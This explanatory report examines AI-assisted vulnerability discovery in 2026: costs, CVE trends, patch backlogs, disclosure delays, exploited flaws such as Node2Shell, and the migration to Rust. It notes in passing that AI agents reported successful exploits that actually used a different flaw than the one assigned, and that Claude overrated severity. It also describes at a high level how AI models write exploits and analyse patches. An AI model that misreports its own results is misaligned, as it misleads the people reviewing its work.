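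These prices do not form a trend, because the searchers did different amounts of work on each flaw. OpenAI's price includes an exploit and a patch, while Anthropic's findings on OpenBSD vary widely in importance. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws OpenAI found. Leaving those out raises OpenAI's price to about $1,900.

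The table covers only computing and model charges, not labor. OpenAI's researchers still review every exploit and patch. That review is justified, since 20 of the 200 exploits the agents reported as successful in an early run used a different flaw from the one assigned. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort.

A search can also be expensive and find little of value. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might unknowingly spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a model and get only uninformative bugs. His firm offers a free alternative, so he has some interest in the comparison.

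Other searches have no published price. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes work with Trail of Bits in which models search other projects for mistakes similar to those in the CVE catalogue. *CyberGym Benchmark* (2026) lists MDASH, a Microsoft bug-finding system, among those tested on the benchmark.

### Does the rise appear in public records?

If AI is finding many more flaws, the number of published vulnerabilities (CVEs) should rise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted CVEs rated high or critical in severity from 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. It left out other sources because some submit unreliable entries. In June 2026 the count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

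The timing suggests that AI caused much of the increase, but the count doesn't record how each flaw was found. Epoch AI notes that the publicity may also have led more people to look for bugs. The figure covers software in all languages, so it doesn't measure the rise in C and C++ flaws specifically.

CVE counts also miss many of the flaws that AI finds. Mozilla grouped 316 internally reported bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs. Other findings are not yet public or have no CVE. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, but its records listed only 230 CVEs.

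The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to a count by The Register cited in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing both the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found. Kovacs's *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. This may be because searchers point AI at the code that outsiders can reach.

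### What can attackers do with the same tools?

An attacker can use the same process up to the confirmed crash, and then needs an exploit instead of a patch. Until recently, writing exploits was much harder for AI than finding flaws. Ben Asher and colleagues spent about $4,000 having Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the Firefox flaws into exploits. Only two attempts succeeded, and both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal defenses. A month later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits.

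Success rates are lower across a wider range of software. *ExploitGym* tests whether models can write working exploits for 898 real vulnerabilities, given an input that triggers each one. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Layers of defense also still help. Mozilla says an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over a machine through Firefox, and its logs record the AI repeatedly trying one attack that an earlier redesign had blocked.

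Attackers also need less skill than before. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code remotely on a target, and had a working exploit the next morning. Free models can help beginners as well. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two of them for six hours to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites used.

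In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker Google had seen using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals planned to attack many systems at once, but their own mistakes probably got in the way. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a web-based administration tool, and rewriting C in Rust is unlikely to stop that kind of attack.

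Attackers can avoid some of defenders' costs. They don't have to remove duplicates, write patches or persuade maintainers to act, and they can stop as soon as they have a flaw that works. A well-funded group could also afford a broad search. OpenAI's agents examined roughly 3 million lines of the kernel for $1.2 million, or about 40 cents a line. At that price, searching the 10 million lines in the low estimate above would cost about $4 million, although other code could cost more or less to search.

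For now, defenders often get the strongest models first. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and OpenAI searched Linux for vulnerabilities with a model it had not yet released. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzing did, but say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly.

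Early access to AI tools helps defenders only if they fix the flaws before attackers get similar tools. The overlap between OpenAI's Linux results and public discussion suggests that people searching separately already find some of the same flaws. Defenders should therefore assume that an attacker with a comparable model could find many of the flaws they have found.

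## How long does a flaw stay open after AI finds it?

Most of the suspected flaws that AI has found in open-source software are still open. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. Developers can fix the most dangerous flaws within two to four weeks, but a fix may take months to reach a hospital or an electrical substation. In two prominent cases in October 2026, attackers were trying exploits within five days of the flaws becoming public.

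Anthropic's figures come from Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. About 50 partner organizations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, while Anthropic searches open-source projects. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can follow only the open-source part, because partners can fix their own products without announcing it.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

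Anthropic's models flag possible flaws. Six outside security firms try to reproduce them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers, who then have to fix them. The table compares Anthropic's November totals with its May totals, which Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* lists by stage.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Average increase per day |
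|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The two dates are 164 days apart, so the daily rates for the reports and patches are:

(5,087 − 1,596) ÷ 164 ≈ 21 reported

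(629 − 97) ÷ 164 ≈ 3 patched

The number of findings that maintainers had received but not patched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

These rates are rough. Anthropic attributed the May count to Mythos Preview, but the November count includes other Claude models. In November the company also stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings. Some of the remaining reports will never need a security fix, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone.

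Findings do not all go through the stages in order. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had passed through a security firm. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers and warns that they may include false alarms. Up to 4,147 confirmed findings had not reached a maintainer. Some of these duplicate known bugs, and others are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

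Maintainers patch serious flaws first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. They had patched 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Anthropic also said that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out the slowest cases, which were still unpatched, so the true average is longer.

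### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, has a much lower opinion of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used two of them.

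Both counts of fixes come from Anthropic. The 629 is the total on its dashboard. The 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in its ledger, a public list of individual findings. The two have differed from the start:

| | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | 97 | 27 |
| September 2026 | 421 | 202 |
| November 2026 | 629 | 217 |

A delay in publication probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it reveals a flaw, to give users time to install the fix. At three or four patches a day, that delay would account for fewer than 200 of the 412 missing fixes. Slow updates may explain more, since Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. In June, VulnCheck noticed ten findings that were still hidden after Anthropic's 90-day deadline had passed.

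The ledger therefore understates the number of fixes. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 between September and November, not 15. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs also suggests more than 217 fixes, since projects usually publish a CVE together with its fix.

The 629 may also be too high, because it could include fixes that haven't been released. The dashboard describes it as a count of released fixes, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch "has landed", and a fix can stay in the source code for a long time before it is released. In February, Joe (2026) checked some earlier flaws that Anthropic had found and saw that Ghostscript, a program for processing documents, had a fix in its source code but not in any released version.

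VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real, because Anthropic has marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. But the percentage applies only to the 6,376 findings that security firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix as real. The 94.2% therefore measures how often Claude describes a real bug, which is less useful to maintainers than how often it finds a new bug worth fixing.

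Claude also tends to overrate how severe flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

Attackers have used only two of the CVEs, but this is weaker evidence that the findings are harmless than it would be if the details were public. Anthropic has kept most of them secret, so attackers would have had to find those flaws themselves. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it a big problem that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check that Anthropic has not altered the details, but they still have to wait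 to learn whether the finding was any good.

Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement for its products. Anthropic sells the models that found the flaws. Cornelißen also has a small competing service that checks every finding before reporting it. The service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and developers have fixed 80% of them.

### Who checks and fixes the findings?

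People cannot check the findings as fast as AI produces them, and the gap is widening. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidate flaws and about 6,000 reviews. Less than a month later, those totals had grown by almost 9,000 candidates but only a few hundred reviews.

The service it launched, OSS Scanner, skips this step. Projects that sign up get free scans, and Anthropic sends them the results without human review, so the maintainers have to check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline for publication.

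Almost all the early findings from Anthropic's AI scans were real. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that security testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 fit to report, marked 11 as real but duplicates, and rejected one. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. When a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify the flaw immediately.

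The developers of curl had a more mixed experience. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, describes receiving 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. The scanner had rated 44 of them low and one medium. The team reached these verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
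- One had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

In its criticism, VulnCheck cites an earlier count, when the curl team had decided that 19 of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six that were, and had yet to judge the other nine. In the final count, the team decided that 40 of 45 were not vulnerabilities. But 41 of the 45 described real problems, and curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

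OSS Scanner had also led to the discovery of one of the worst flaws in curl in years. CVE-2026-92392, a use-after-free, could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading a file to it. An Anthropic researcher reported it on 15 September, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. The team shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six and released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less severe flaws.

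Maintainers cannot ignore the many minor reports, because one of them might reveal a serious flaw. Stenberg says that the invented reports that once plagued curl have almost disappeared since spring 2026. The project now receives many accurate reports, which take longer to handle. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js have described the same problem, according to etn.se's *New problem*, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

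Some projects have taken a break from security work. Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that the foundation still published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total, and had reached 146 for the year by late October, compared with three in all of 2025.

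Neither team knows of an attack that resulted from its break, and curl's developers returned rested. But anyone who found a flaw in curl on 1 July had to wait 33 days before the developers would look at it, while attackers could keep searching for flaws.

Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than open-source projects can. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open source's reliance on volunteers and coordinated reporting.

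Projects can also reduce the number of useless reports by defining in advance which attacks matter to them. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans using such a definition cost about a fifth less and spared maintainers findings outside it.

### From corrected code to a running system

The next steps after a source fix are a numbered release and an advisory, a notice that explains which versions are vulnerable. The time to a release varies widely:

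| Software | Starting point | Numbered release with the fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | Report, 10 March 2026 | 24 March | 14 days |
| curl | Report, 15 September | 14 October | 29 days |
| libIEC61850, for electrical substations | First public fix, 8 May | 23 July | 76 days |
| Brotli, a compression library | Public fix, 27 February | Late October | About 8 months |
| DCMTK, for medical images | First public fix, 12 May | None by the time of the advisory | At least 7 weeks |

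The nginx dates come from Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx*, and the DCMTK and libIEC61850 dates come from Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*. AI-assisted reviewers found nine flaws in total in DCMTK, which is used in hospitals, and libIEC61850, which is used in substations, taking less than a week for each. CISA coordinated the disclosures for both projects. The reports were precise enough for the maintainers to confirm the flaws and begin correcting the source code within a day.

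The steps after that took weeks. One of the DCMTK flaws let a stranger read patients' scheduling records, but the advisory came seven weeks after the fixes began to appear. Even then, the project had not released a numbered version, so operators could get the fixes only in a snapshot of the source code. For libIEC61850, the release and the advisory came together after 11 weeks. The worst flaw in libIEC61850 let an attacker take control through the first message of a connection, at least in a laboratory version without the usual defenses. Neither advisory reports an attack.

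A hospital or utility usually cannot rebuild the products it has bought, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to safety-test an updated version, and then for a maintenance window. Sometimes a technician has to visit the site. Agarwal contrasts this with ordinary software, where a fix often reaches users within days through an established package channel.

Installation is the hardest step to measure from outside. Anthropic's count ends with the upstream patch, and Agarwal gives no installation dates for hospitals or substations. The 76 days for libIEC61850 are therefore a minimum for any substation that waited for the numbered release, because they don't include the manufacturer's work or the operator's delay.

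### How a patch gives away the flaw

The fix for the `greet` function at the start of this reference adds one line, which checks that the name has at most ten characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can see where the flaw is and that an eleventh character in the name triggers it. Real patches are longer and often mix several changes, so finding the line that fixes the flaw used to take an expert's time.

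An AI system can do much of the reading needed to find the flaw that a patch fixes. *Inside the Fix* (Dahan, 2026) describes how researchers at Akamai, an internet security company, used a tool called PatchDiff-AI on a Microsoft patch from February 2026. The tool worked out the root cause of the flaw, and the researchers matched it to an exploit that they attribute to a Russian state group. The attackers were already using the flaw, so they had not needed the patch.

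A patch for one product can also reveal the same flaw in others. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI's Codex helped find an HTTP/2 bomb that crashes servers in seconds* describes a flaw that the security company Calif found in several web servers. Calif's researchers said any capable AI model could turn the published fixes into a working exploit. They had used the same fixes to discover that Microsoft's IIS and two other servers were also vulnerable.

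The danger is greatest when a fix is public but nobody has explained that it matters. In February 2025 the software company Ivanti released an update that looked routine but fixed a security flaw. According to Agarwal, investigators at the security company Mandiant think a group linked to China studied the update. The group was attacking Ivanti's customers by mid-March, weeks before the advisory about the flaw.

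Some projects now accept more of this risk to save labor. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so work on a fix may be visible for weeks before a release. Stenberg concedes this gives attackers slightly more time, but hopes outsiders will help check the fixes. Researchers already run each newly announced curl fix through AI models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

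### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Gascón says both flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, let attackers run code on a server without logging in.

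Word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Such limits can protect a server before its operator installs a fix, but they also keep out ordinary visitors.

By 26 October, attackers had exploited decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. We can't infer from this how many sites had installed the fix, because attackers may have needed more time or found fewer reachable servers than people feared.

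Operators also had other emergencies that same week. Gascón listed a maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, which many companies use to store code; a certificate authority whose keys anyone could recover; and a flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

### Node2Shell

The Node.js flaw, known as Node2Shell, was an out-of-bounds write in Brotli, a Google library that compresses web pages and other data. An attacker could send crafted data to a program and possibly run code when the program decompressed it. *Broccoli2shell* (Bar, 2026) credits the discovery to Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of Codex Security, OpenAI's AI-based bug-finding service.

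Zorz (2026) reports in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that the fix had been in Brotli's public repository since 27 February, without a release or an advisory. For 236 days, anyone could have compared the old code with the new while other products still shipped with the old code.

After the disclosure, defenders and attackers both moved within days:

- On 21 October, the Node.js project disclosed the flaw and released fixed versions.
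- On 22 October, Masas (2026), in *Node2Shell*, demonstrated code execution on an official Node.js build. It took several attempts.
- By 26 October, Microsoft and the maintainers of affected Python packages had released their own fixes, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Node2Shell*.
- On 26 October, the security company ELLIO reported that its sensors had recorded attackers using a public exploit.

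Previdian's *CVE-2026-111497 Exploitation Attempts Observed* records attempts on other sensors from 27 October, and CISA has since added CVE-2026-111497 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Sensors detect attempts, so these reports do not show how many real servers attackers took over. ELLIO had previously seen the same internet address sending PHP2Shell exploits, which suggests that at least one attacker was trying each new flaw as it appeared.

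The fixes will take much longer to reach every copy. Brotli's C decoder is small and needs no other libraries, so developers have pasted it into databases, font software and many other programs. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) warns that each copy needs its own fix, and that updating Node.js or a Linux system's Brotli package will leave many of them unfixed. A copy is dangerous only if the program using it decompresses data from an attacker. Three older versions of Node.js are also vulnerable, but their developers no longer support them and will not fix them.

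In both October cases, attacks began within five days of the official disclosure. These two flaws were not typical. They received enormous publicity and affected software that anyone on the internet could reach, whereas VulnCheck has seen attacks on fewer than 1% of the CVEs it traced to Anthropic. But for a flaw that attackers want to exploit, five days is far shorter than the 76 days that substation operators waited just for a release.

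### How much time do AI-written patches save?

AI can write a patch in minutes. The finalists in DARPA's challenge took 45 minutes on average. Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its reports when its tools produce one. At curl, some of the suggested fixes for the 45 findings were almost exactly what the team needed. More often, a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the results.

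Faster patching would help most with the thousands of reports waiting for volunteers. If AI halved the work on each report and maintainers spent all the time saved on patching more flaws, they would go from about three patches a day to six, but Anthropic alone sends 21 reports a day. To keep up, they would need to handle each report in about a seventh of the time it takes now, including the checking and testing that a suggested patch still requires.

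For industrial software, writing the patch is a tiny part of the delay. The maintainers of libIEC61850 began correcting their code within a day of the report, so an instant patch would have cut the wait from about 77 days to 76. Manufacturers would still have had to build and test their products, and utilities would have had to schedule the installation.

Agarwal proposes shortening the delay at other stages. When a fix has to become public before a release is ready, the project could publish an interim advisory so that operators at least know which systems to isolate. Hospitals and utilities could also use their purchase contracts to require suppliers to list each product's components, watch those components for fixes and say promptly whether an advisory applies.

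## How fast has code moved to memory-safe languages so far?

Large projects have added memory-safe code without reducing their C and C++ code. Android, the most successful case, had gained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, but Google was still adding C++ almost as quickly. The Linux kernel gains about 15 lines of C for every line of Rust. Most makers of embedded equipment have not moved beyond trials.

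### Android's record

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. According to Google, the team left most of the old C and C++ in place and worked to make it easy for old and new code to call each other. Android developers already used Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe but don't give the low-level control that parts of an operating system need. Rust gave them an alternative to C++ for those parts.

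Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The share fell below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 (The Hacker News, 2025) to a projected 36 in 2024, which Google estimated from the 27 it had counted by September.

The change of language probably caused much of this fall, but perhaps not all of it, because Google was also making its remaining C and C++ safer in other ways. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) repeats Google's warning that the correlation doesn't prove causation. The figures end in 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

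Vander Stoep puts the Rust in Android at roughly 5 million lines. Google's developers wrote very little of it before 2023. In 2024 they added about as much Rust as C++, and in the first three quarters of 2025 they added slightly more. Spreading the total over different periods gives a range for the yearly rate:

5 million ÷ 6 years (2020–2025) ≈ 0.8 million lines a year

5 million ÷ 3 years (2023–2025) ≈ 1.7 million lines a year

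The recent rate is probably closer to the second figure, but it could be lower if the 5 million lines include code from outside Google, which the yearly comparison with C++ excludes.

That comparison counts lines added minus lines deleted. By that measure, Android's Google-written C++ was still growing in 2025, by nearly as many lines as its Rust. In the terms used earlier, Google has lowered *A* but done little to improve *R*.

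Google's engineers also found Rust easier to work with. They undid medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Teams that finish work sooner in Rust have a reason to use it even without pressure from the security department.

The comparison matches changes by size, and many of the engineers write both languages, but it does not account for difficulty. If engineers use Rust mainly for new components, Rust changes are less likely to break old code, which could explain part of the gap. The figures are also for writing new code and may not hold for translating old code.

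### Why a share of vulnerabilities is not a share of code

Most of Android's code was still memory-unsafe in 2024, when memory-safety flaws made up only 24% of vulnerabilities. Most known flaws were in recent code, so changing the language of new code was enough to have a large effect. The fall from 76% to under 20% therefore does not mean that Google replaced three quarters of Android's unsafe code.

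The share also depends on how many other flaws people find. Dividing each year's memory-safety flaws by their share gives the approximate total:

2019: 223 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 293 vulnerabilities, of which 70 were of other kinds

2024: 36 ÷ 0.24 = 150 vulnerabilities, of which 114 were of other kinds

The number of other flaws apparently rose by more than half. If it had stayed at 70, the 36 memory-safety flaws would have made up 34% of the total instead of 24%. The number of memory-safety flaws, which fell by 84%, is therefore a better measure of progress than their share of the total. Neither figure measures how much C and C++ code remains.

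### The Linux kernel

Rust entered the Linux kernel as an experiment in version 6.1, at the end of 2022. The kernel's maintainers declared the experiment a success in December 2025. Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 7.0 Is a Bit More Rusty* (2026) reports that Rust lost its experimental label in version 7.0, in April 2026, and that developers use it mostly for new device drivers.

*Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026), by an editor at the Linux news site LWN, counts the code in three versions. A later count by sk covers an early test version of 7.2. This table excludes header files, which hold another 8.4 million lines in 7.2.

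| Kernel version | Lines of C | Lines of Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 6.17 (September 2025) | 18,951,000 | 23,000 |
| 6.18 (late 2025) | 19,042,000 | 36,000 |
| 6.19 (February 2026) | 19,223,000 | 89,000 |
| 7.2, test version (June 2026) | 19,610,000 | 114,000 |

Most of the jump in version 6.19 came from syn, an outside library that kernel developers copied in. It helps the compiler process Rust code during the kernel build and does not run on the finished system.

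The period after version 6.19 gives a better idea of normal progress. Over three development cycles, the kernel gained 25,000 lines of Rust and 387,000 lines of C, so Rust made up about 6% of the growth. With a new version roughly every nine weeks, that comes to about 48,000 lines of Rust and 750,000 lines of C a year.

Rust is growing quickly from a very small base. *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2025), a conference talk by the project's leader, showed that the Linux kernel's own Rust code had more than quadrupled in a year. Growth has slowed since. If the syn library accounted for the whole jump in 6.19, the remaining Rust code grew from 36,000 lines to 61,000 over the next three releases, a pace that would less than triple it in a year.

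Few of these lines run on many machines. Ojeda listed seven parts of the main kernel that use Rust, including two unfinished graphics drivers and a program that draws a QR code when the system crashes. The Rust driver that reached the most people, ashmem, lets Android programs share memory. It was not in the main kernel, but Google ships it with Android 16 on kernel 6.12. Ojeda expected it to reach millions of the roughly 4 billion Android devices within months.

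A Rust driver also doesn't reduce the amount of C until someone removes the C version. The kernel now has both C and Rust versions of Binder, which passes messages between Android programs. Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026) quotes Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, as saying in June that the C version "will go away soon".

On servers, the move to Rust depends on Linux distributions, which decide what parts of the kernel their users get. Debian, one of the largest, has turned on Rust support in its kernel. Most of its users will get this support with the next stable release, though a server will still run Rust code only if it needs one of the few drivers that use Rust.

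New rules could speed up the move. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, said in December 2025 that his group was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C, according to LWN's *Leading items* (2025). He also thought the core of the kernel should not depend on Rust for another year or two. A ban on new C drivers would not apply to existing ones, including the very large one for AMD graphics chips.

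### Chromium, Windows and Ubuntu

By November 2025, Chromium's developers had replaced the components that read PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format, with Rust versions. Any web page can send data to these components, so they are among the most exposed parts of the browser. Vander Stoep gives no line counts for them. Chrome normally updates itself, so the new versions can reach users within weeks. Other programs that read PNG files with the C library libpng don't benefit from the change.

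Google has also written a Rust component to encrypt messages between phones. In November 2025 it was still planned for a future release of the Google Messages app, while another Rust component, which detects nearby devices, was already running in Google Play Services.

Microsoft has published less about Windows. In 2023 David Weston, who ran operating-system security there, said a new version of the company's text-drawing library contained 152,000 lines of Rust and a graphics component of the Windows kernel had 36,000. Those 188,000 lines equal about 0.4% of the 50 million usually cited for Windows. Developers include the new text library with their own apps, so it does not remove the older one built into Windows.

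Security Boulevard lists a report that Microsoft was also rewriting a core part of Microsoft 365 from C# into Rust, but this does not count as migration to a memory-safe language because C# is already memory-safe.

Ubuntu has switched to Rust for some small programs that nearly every user has. Version 25.10, released in October 2025, made Rust versions the default for sudo, which lets a user run commands with an administrator's powers, and for the basic commands that handle files and text. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, made the change to prepare for the long-term support version of April 2026. Organisations that stay on an older long-term support version keep the C programs until they upgrade.

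Debian and Ubuntu also share APT, the program that installs and updates their software. Debian's developers planned to make APT require Rust from May 2026, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code*. Anyone who maintains Debian for an unusual processor would then need a working Rust compiler for it.

Ubuntu's version of sudo began with Prossimo, a project of the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Prossimo pays developers to write Rust replacements for exposed C programs. Besides sudo, it has supported software that sets computers' clocks, looks up internet addresses and encrypts connections. Let's Encrypt uses the clock software on its servers.

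These projects produce finished replacements, but each distribution, company or administrator must choose to switch. A Rust encryption library does not protect a product that still uses OpenSSL. Public money may help with the switch. Hugo announced in *Blogs by Hugo* that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had chosen Tweede golf, a Dutch company that worked on the new sudo, to give important open-source projects free help moving to memory-safe code.

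The stages look like this across the main cases:

| Case | Code written | Shipped by default | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 5 million lines of Rust | Yes | On phones with recent versions |
| Linux kernel | 114,000 lines | Depends on the distribution and hardware | One Android driver, on millions of devices |
| Chromium | Three parsers | Yes | On browsers that update |
| Windows | 188,000 lines by 2023 | In part | Unknown |
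| Ubuntu | Rust versions of sudo and basic commands | Since October 2025 | On machines with recent versions |
| Prossimo | Several replacement programs | Its sudo, in Ubuntu | Mostly unknown |

### The roadmaps due by 1 January 2026

Governments have mostly asked for plans. In October 2024, CISA and the FBI told software makers serving critical infrastructure to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026 for existing products written in memory-unsafe languages. Each roadmap should explain how the company will eliminate memory-safety vulnerabilities, starting with the most important code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption.

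News coverage made the request sound stricter than it was. The title *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse, 2024) suggests a deadline for giving up the languages, but a company could meet the request by publishing a plan and keep using C for years. Crouse does explain that the guidance is a set of recommendations, not binding rules. CISA (2025) again called it voluntary when the agencies revised it in January 2025.

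Nobody knows how many companies complied, because CISA has not published a count and does not check. More than 150 companies have signed its Secure by Design pledge, according to F5 (2026), but signing is not evidence that a company complied, because signatories promise to measurably reduce at least one class of vulnerability and can choose one unrelated to memory.

Well before the deadline, the agencies had described what a good roadmap contains. NSA's *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023) announced guidance that roadmaps should include phases with dates and outcomes, and a plan for dealing with unsafe code from other suppliers. CISA also suggested setting a date after which all new products would use a memory-safe language.

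F5, whose equipment directs and filters network traffic for large organizations, published its roadmap on 13 February 2026, six weeks late. The company says it will steadily reduce high-risk memory-unsafe code, and groups the work under four headings:

- Developers will prevent flaws through safer coding, and will use memory-safe languages "where appropriate" for new components or major rewrites.
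- Automated tools will look for flaws earlier in development.
- Products will limit the damage that an attacker can do with a flaw.
- The company will track vulnerabilities to demonstrate that risk is falling.

All four would help, but F5 gives no dates, no amounts of code and no list of components to replace. It also does not state how much C and C++ it has now. A customer who checked back in 2028 could not tell whether the company was on schedule. Other vendors may have published better plans, but they had little reason to, since CISA's request set no penalty for a vague one.

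### Why infrastructure vendors are slower than Google

Google can decide which languages Android's core developers use, and it releases security updates every month. Its developers also write a lot of new code. In the simulation that Google based on projects like Android, the code doubles in size every six years. If every new line were memory-safe, half of the code would be memory-safe after six years, even if nobody rewrote the old code.

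The same policy achieves much less in a product that changes slowly. Suppose the software in an industrial controller grows by 2% a year. After six years of writing every new line in Rust, the safe share would be:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.02⁶ ≈ 11%

The 2% is invented, but many controllers do the same job for decades and their makers have few reasons to add features. Makers can move such products to memory-safe languages only by replacing old code.

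New code may not reach equipment that is already running. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a project that maintains Linux for industrial use, supports each of its kernels for at least 10 years because power plants and railways may run the same system for 10 to 50 years. Yoshitake Kobayashi, presenting the project's work at a conference in Japan in December 2025, said it supported five kernels: 4.4, 4.19, 5.10, 6.1 and 6.12.

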